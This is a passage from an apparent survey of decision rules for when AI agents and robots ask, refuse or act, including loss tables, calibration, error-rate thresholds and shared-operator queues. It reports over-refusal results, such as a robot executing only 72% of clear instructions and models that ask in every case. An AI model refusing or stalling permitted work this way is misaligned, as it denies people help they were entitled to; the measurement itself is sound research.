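An agent may also need to refuse an instruction. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a decision layer for robots that take spoken or written instructions. The layer assigns probabilities to the instruction being clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then picks the response with the lowest expected loss, using a table that the robot's owner sets.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
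|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is clear with probability 0.94 and unsafe with probability 0.06. Executing it has an expected loss of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, and asking has an expected loss of 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 = 1.06, so the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the expected loss is 1.0 for executing and 1.05 for asking, so the robot executes.

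The "ask" row is fixed, so the robot doesn't work out what it would do after the reply. Derner also derives when asking is optimal if it does. Let q be the cost of a question, p_c the probability of condition c, and κ(c) the expected loss from the decision after the reply. Asking is best when

q + Σ p_c κ(c) < min(expected loss of executing, expected loss of refusing)

This is the expected-gain rule for one question, since the agent asks only when the answer would reduce the expected loss by more than q. It assumes that the probabilities are right and that the later loss depends only on the condition.

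Derner tested a value-of-information version that estimates κ(c) from 141 practice exchanges. With household instructions, the average cost of a whole exchange, including the question and the later decision, was 0.637 with this version and 0.615 with the fixed row. In two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, the average cost was 0.348 with this version and 0.352 with the fixed row. The value-of-information version brought no clear benefit, even on the measure it was designed to improve. This may be because it uses a single average κ for each condition, estimated from a small sample.

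With the fixed row, CATWAY had an average loss of 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57 for a prompt that stated the losses and 0.83 for one that didn't. The tests used three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. With CATWAY, the robot executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of these six configurations, but it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. In the new settings, CATWAY was significantly better than the prompt with the losses in only two of the six configurations, and it needs eleven model calls per decision instead of one. Derner chose the design from 120 variants by applying a fixed rule to the calibration data, but defined the variants and the rule after seeing test results.

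### Whether the agent's confidence is good enough

All of these calculations need probabilities, and language models often supply poor ones. In the repair study, one model gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 for every dropped object. Another gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause couldn't be determined. When Pathak and Krishna moved the "cannot be determined" option from last to first in the list of answers, refusals fell from between 78% and 100% to at most 6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type they tried.

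The models were no better at deciding when to ask. Three asked in every case, whether a question cost 1 or 10, and another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. The only useful confidence signal was the internal probability that one model, Pixtral, assigned to its answer. Using it recovered 56% of what the robot would have gained by knowing exactly when it was wrong. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy. They used about 35 cases per failure type and tested open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

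An agent can also misunderstand a correct answer. When four of the models asked, their final accuracy rose from 40% or less to between 70% and 81%, but the answers they received used the same words as the list of causes. When the person instead described what they had seen, such as the object sliding out of the fingers, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. The error rate in the formula therefore has to include the agent's misunderstandings as well as the operator's mistakes.

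Sampling the same model repeatedly is a common substitute for stated confidence. Derner sampled ten classifications of each instruction, and in 74% to 98% of cases, depending on the configuration, all ten agreed. A unanimous vote for "clear" needs some allowance for error. Derner uses a constant ν, fitted to labelled examples, which gives "clear" a probability of

(10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν)

With the losses above, the robot executes only if this value is more than 0.893, which requires ν to be below 5/12. In two of the six configurations, the fitted ν was slightly above 5/12, so a robot that relied on the vote alone never executed a clear instruction.

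CATWAY avoids this by combining the vote with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is. A regression fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns the vote and ratings into probabilities. On a separate set of navigation instructions, this method reduced the average loss in the two problem configurations from 0.49 to 0.13 and 0.09.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested a rule for choosing which question to ask. The rule lists up to five interpretations of what the user needs, simulates the replies to up to four questions, and selects the question expected to most increase the probability of the leading interpretation. Its estimates of each question's value had a rank correlation of 0.00 with a judge's ratings. An agent using the rule earned 4.5 points less reward than an agent with a fixed budget of interruptions that asked the same number of questions.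 This is weak evidence against expected gain because the rule measures certainty about the user's meaning and leaves out how serious a misunderstanding would be.

### Limiting missed help

Some developers would rather set a tolerable error rate than decide how much a person's attention is worth. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, count a "missed-support error" whenever an agent acts alone and help would have materially improved its output. They want the agent to ask as rarely as possible while missing at most a chosen fraction of the occasions when help would make such an improvement. They prove that the best policy asks whenever the probability that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold.

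That probability resembles an expected gain, but it leaves out the size of the improvement and the cost of the question. With a perfect operator, an answer corrects the robot on half of its visits to R and a fifth of its visits to C. Because the robot visits C far more often, asking only at R catches just 12% of the occasions when an answer would correct it. To miss at most 10% of those occasions, the robot must also ask on about 89% of its visits to C, whether a question costs 0.5 or 5.

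For tasks with a checkable answer, Kiyani and colleagues count help as useful if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Help that turns a right answer into a wrong one counts as useless, not as harmful. If the operator errs 25% of the time, help at C is useful with probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, but following it lowers the robot's accuracy from 80% to 75%. They note that a graded measure could replace their yes-or-no one. If that measure could also be negative, a threshold on its average would be an expected-gain rule.

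In practice the agent doesn't know the probability, so it uses a score s and adjusts a threshold λ as it works. It asks whenever s ≥ λ, and below the threshold it still asks with a small probability μ. Without these random questions, it would never find out that it had missed useful help. If α is the target error rate and η the step size, the threshold changes only after help that proved useful:

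- after a question above the threshold, λ rises by ηα
- after a random question below it, λ falls by (η/μ)(1 − μ − α)

With η = 0.015, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the rise is 0.003 and the fall is 0.105. The fall is larger partly because each random question represents about ten similar occasions, most of which the agent never checked.

Over a long run, this procedure guarantees an error rate close to α for any data, even if the score is poor. With these settings and 95% confidence, the bound allows the error rate to exceed α by up to about 0.74 after 1,000 occasions when help would have been useful, and by up to about 0.06 after 100,000.

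A better score reduces the number of questions. Kiyani and colleagues tested three models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, with simulated help. They set the target error rate, α, to the rate at which each model missed useful help when it decided for itself whether to ask. A score learned from the text of the task needed fewer questions than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of model and task. The model's raw confidence was an unreliable score and led to far more questions in some combinations. Errors could still be frequent, as the target was 34% in one household-planning test.

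### Answers that arrive late

An answer is worth nothing if it arrives after the agent has acted. If the operator takes one step to reply, the robot can ask about C while it is in the hall and have the answer when it reaches a junction, or it can ask on arrival and wait. Suppose the operator is perfect and each step of waiting reduces the gain by w. Asking on arrival at either junction gives a net gain of 0.51 − w. Asking about C in the hall, and waiting only if the robot ends up at R, gives 0.485 − 0.05w. The early question is better when w exceeds about 0.026. Ask When Impacts Next Action does not account for this delay, so a robot using it would continue to the junction without asking.

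A confidence threshold does not account for delay either. An expected-gain calculation can, but the agent then has to predict when the answer will arrive and what it could do in the meantime. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that, under value-of-information theories, the timing of a clarification should matter in long tasks, but that earlier work on language-model agents had not measured the effect.

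Wang and colleagues model an agent that can search its records for a missing fact, ask a person who is available only some of the time, or get on with work that doesn't need the fact. Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

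This probability replaces the posterior over environments. Once an agent with no other work has sent its question, it should keep searching while the person is away as long as

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

where c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's answer, w the cost of each period of delay and a the chance that the person is available in a given period. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods, and the agent can then withdraw its question. With p = 0.6, α = 0.5, a = 0.5, w = η = 1 and c = 0.1, the agent stops after five failed searches.

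Whether the agent should search before asking depends on the cost of notifying the operator. With the same numbers, the agent should ask at once if a notification costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three failed searches if it costs 8.

An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because it can carry on after sending the question and so loses less time waiting than an idle agent, which may as well search first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the agent has one extra unit of work. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's time.

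### Several agents, one person

When agents share an operator, each question can delay the others. Suppose one robot is waiting at R and another at C, and the operator has time to answer only one before both must move. The question at C has a net gain of 0.3 on its own, but answering it would mean losing the net gain of 4.5 from the question at R.

Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated separately for each task can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A has a delay cost of 4 per period, and its missing fact is in the records with probability 0.75. Task B has a delay cost of 1, and its fact is in the records with probability 0.1. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. Adding a third task, C, whose fact only the person knows, reverses the order.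 The expected total cost is now 7.36 if the person answers B first and 7.65 if they answer A first, because A's agent will probably find its fact while the person is answering B, which leaves the person free for C.

An exact solution takes too long with many tasks, so Wang and colleagues solve each task and each pair of tasks exactly. If V_i is the lowest expected cost of task i with a person to itself, and V_ij that of tasks i and j sharing one, the price of sharing is

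Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

For two agents that can only wait for the person, the added cost is the smaller of their two delay costs multiplied by the average wait. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the average wait is 2 periods and the added cost is 1 × 2 = 2. The Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the total future cost by summing these added costs and the costs of the separate tasks. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost.

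This is related to expected gain but solves a different problem. The agents are never allowed to act on a guess, and every answer is correct, so asking a question saves time but doesn't prevent mistakes. The costs V_i and V_ij also account for later searches and questions, which Expected Myopic Gain leaves out.

In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum. Without the sharing prices, its cost was 1.24% above the optimum on average and 21% above it in the worst case. The pairwise policy's cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, one of which was to always ask about the most urgent task. The sharing prices reduced cost more as the queue grew, by 12% with 48 tasks.

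Wang and colleagues also tested language-model agents that chose suppliers from sets of documents and could ask a simulated person for the missing delivery deadline. The sharing prices made a difference mainly when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive. In that setting, agents that ignored the queue never searched and asked four questions per set of four tasks. Agents using the pairwise policy searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions per set, with an average saving of 11%. The savings varied widely across the ten sets, but the average was close to the 9% the model had predicted.

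The policy needs estimates of how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed. When Wang and colleagues gave the policy wrong estimates, its average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, but the cost for individual sets of tasks was up to 10% higher. The worst average came from underestimating the person's availability by 0.2, where the policy that ignored the queue did slightly better, at 0.53% above the optimum.
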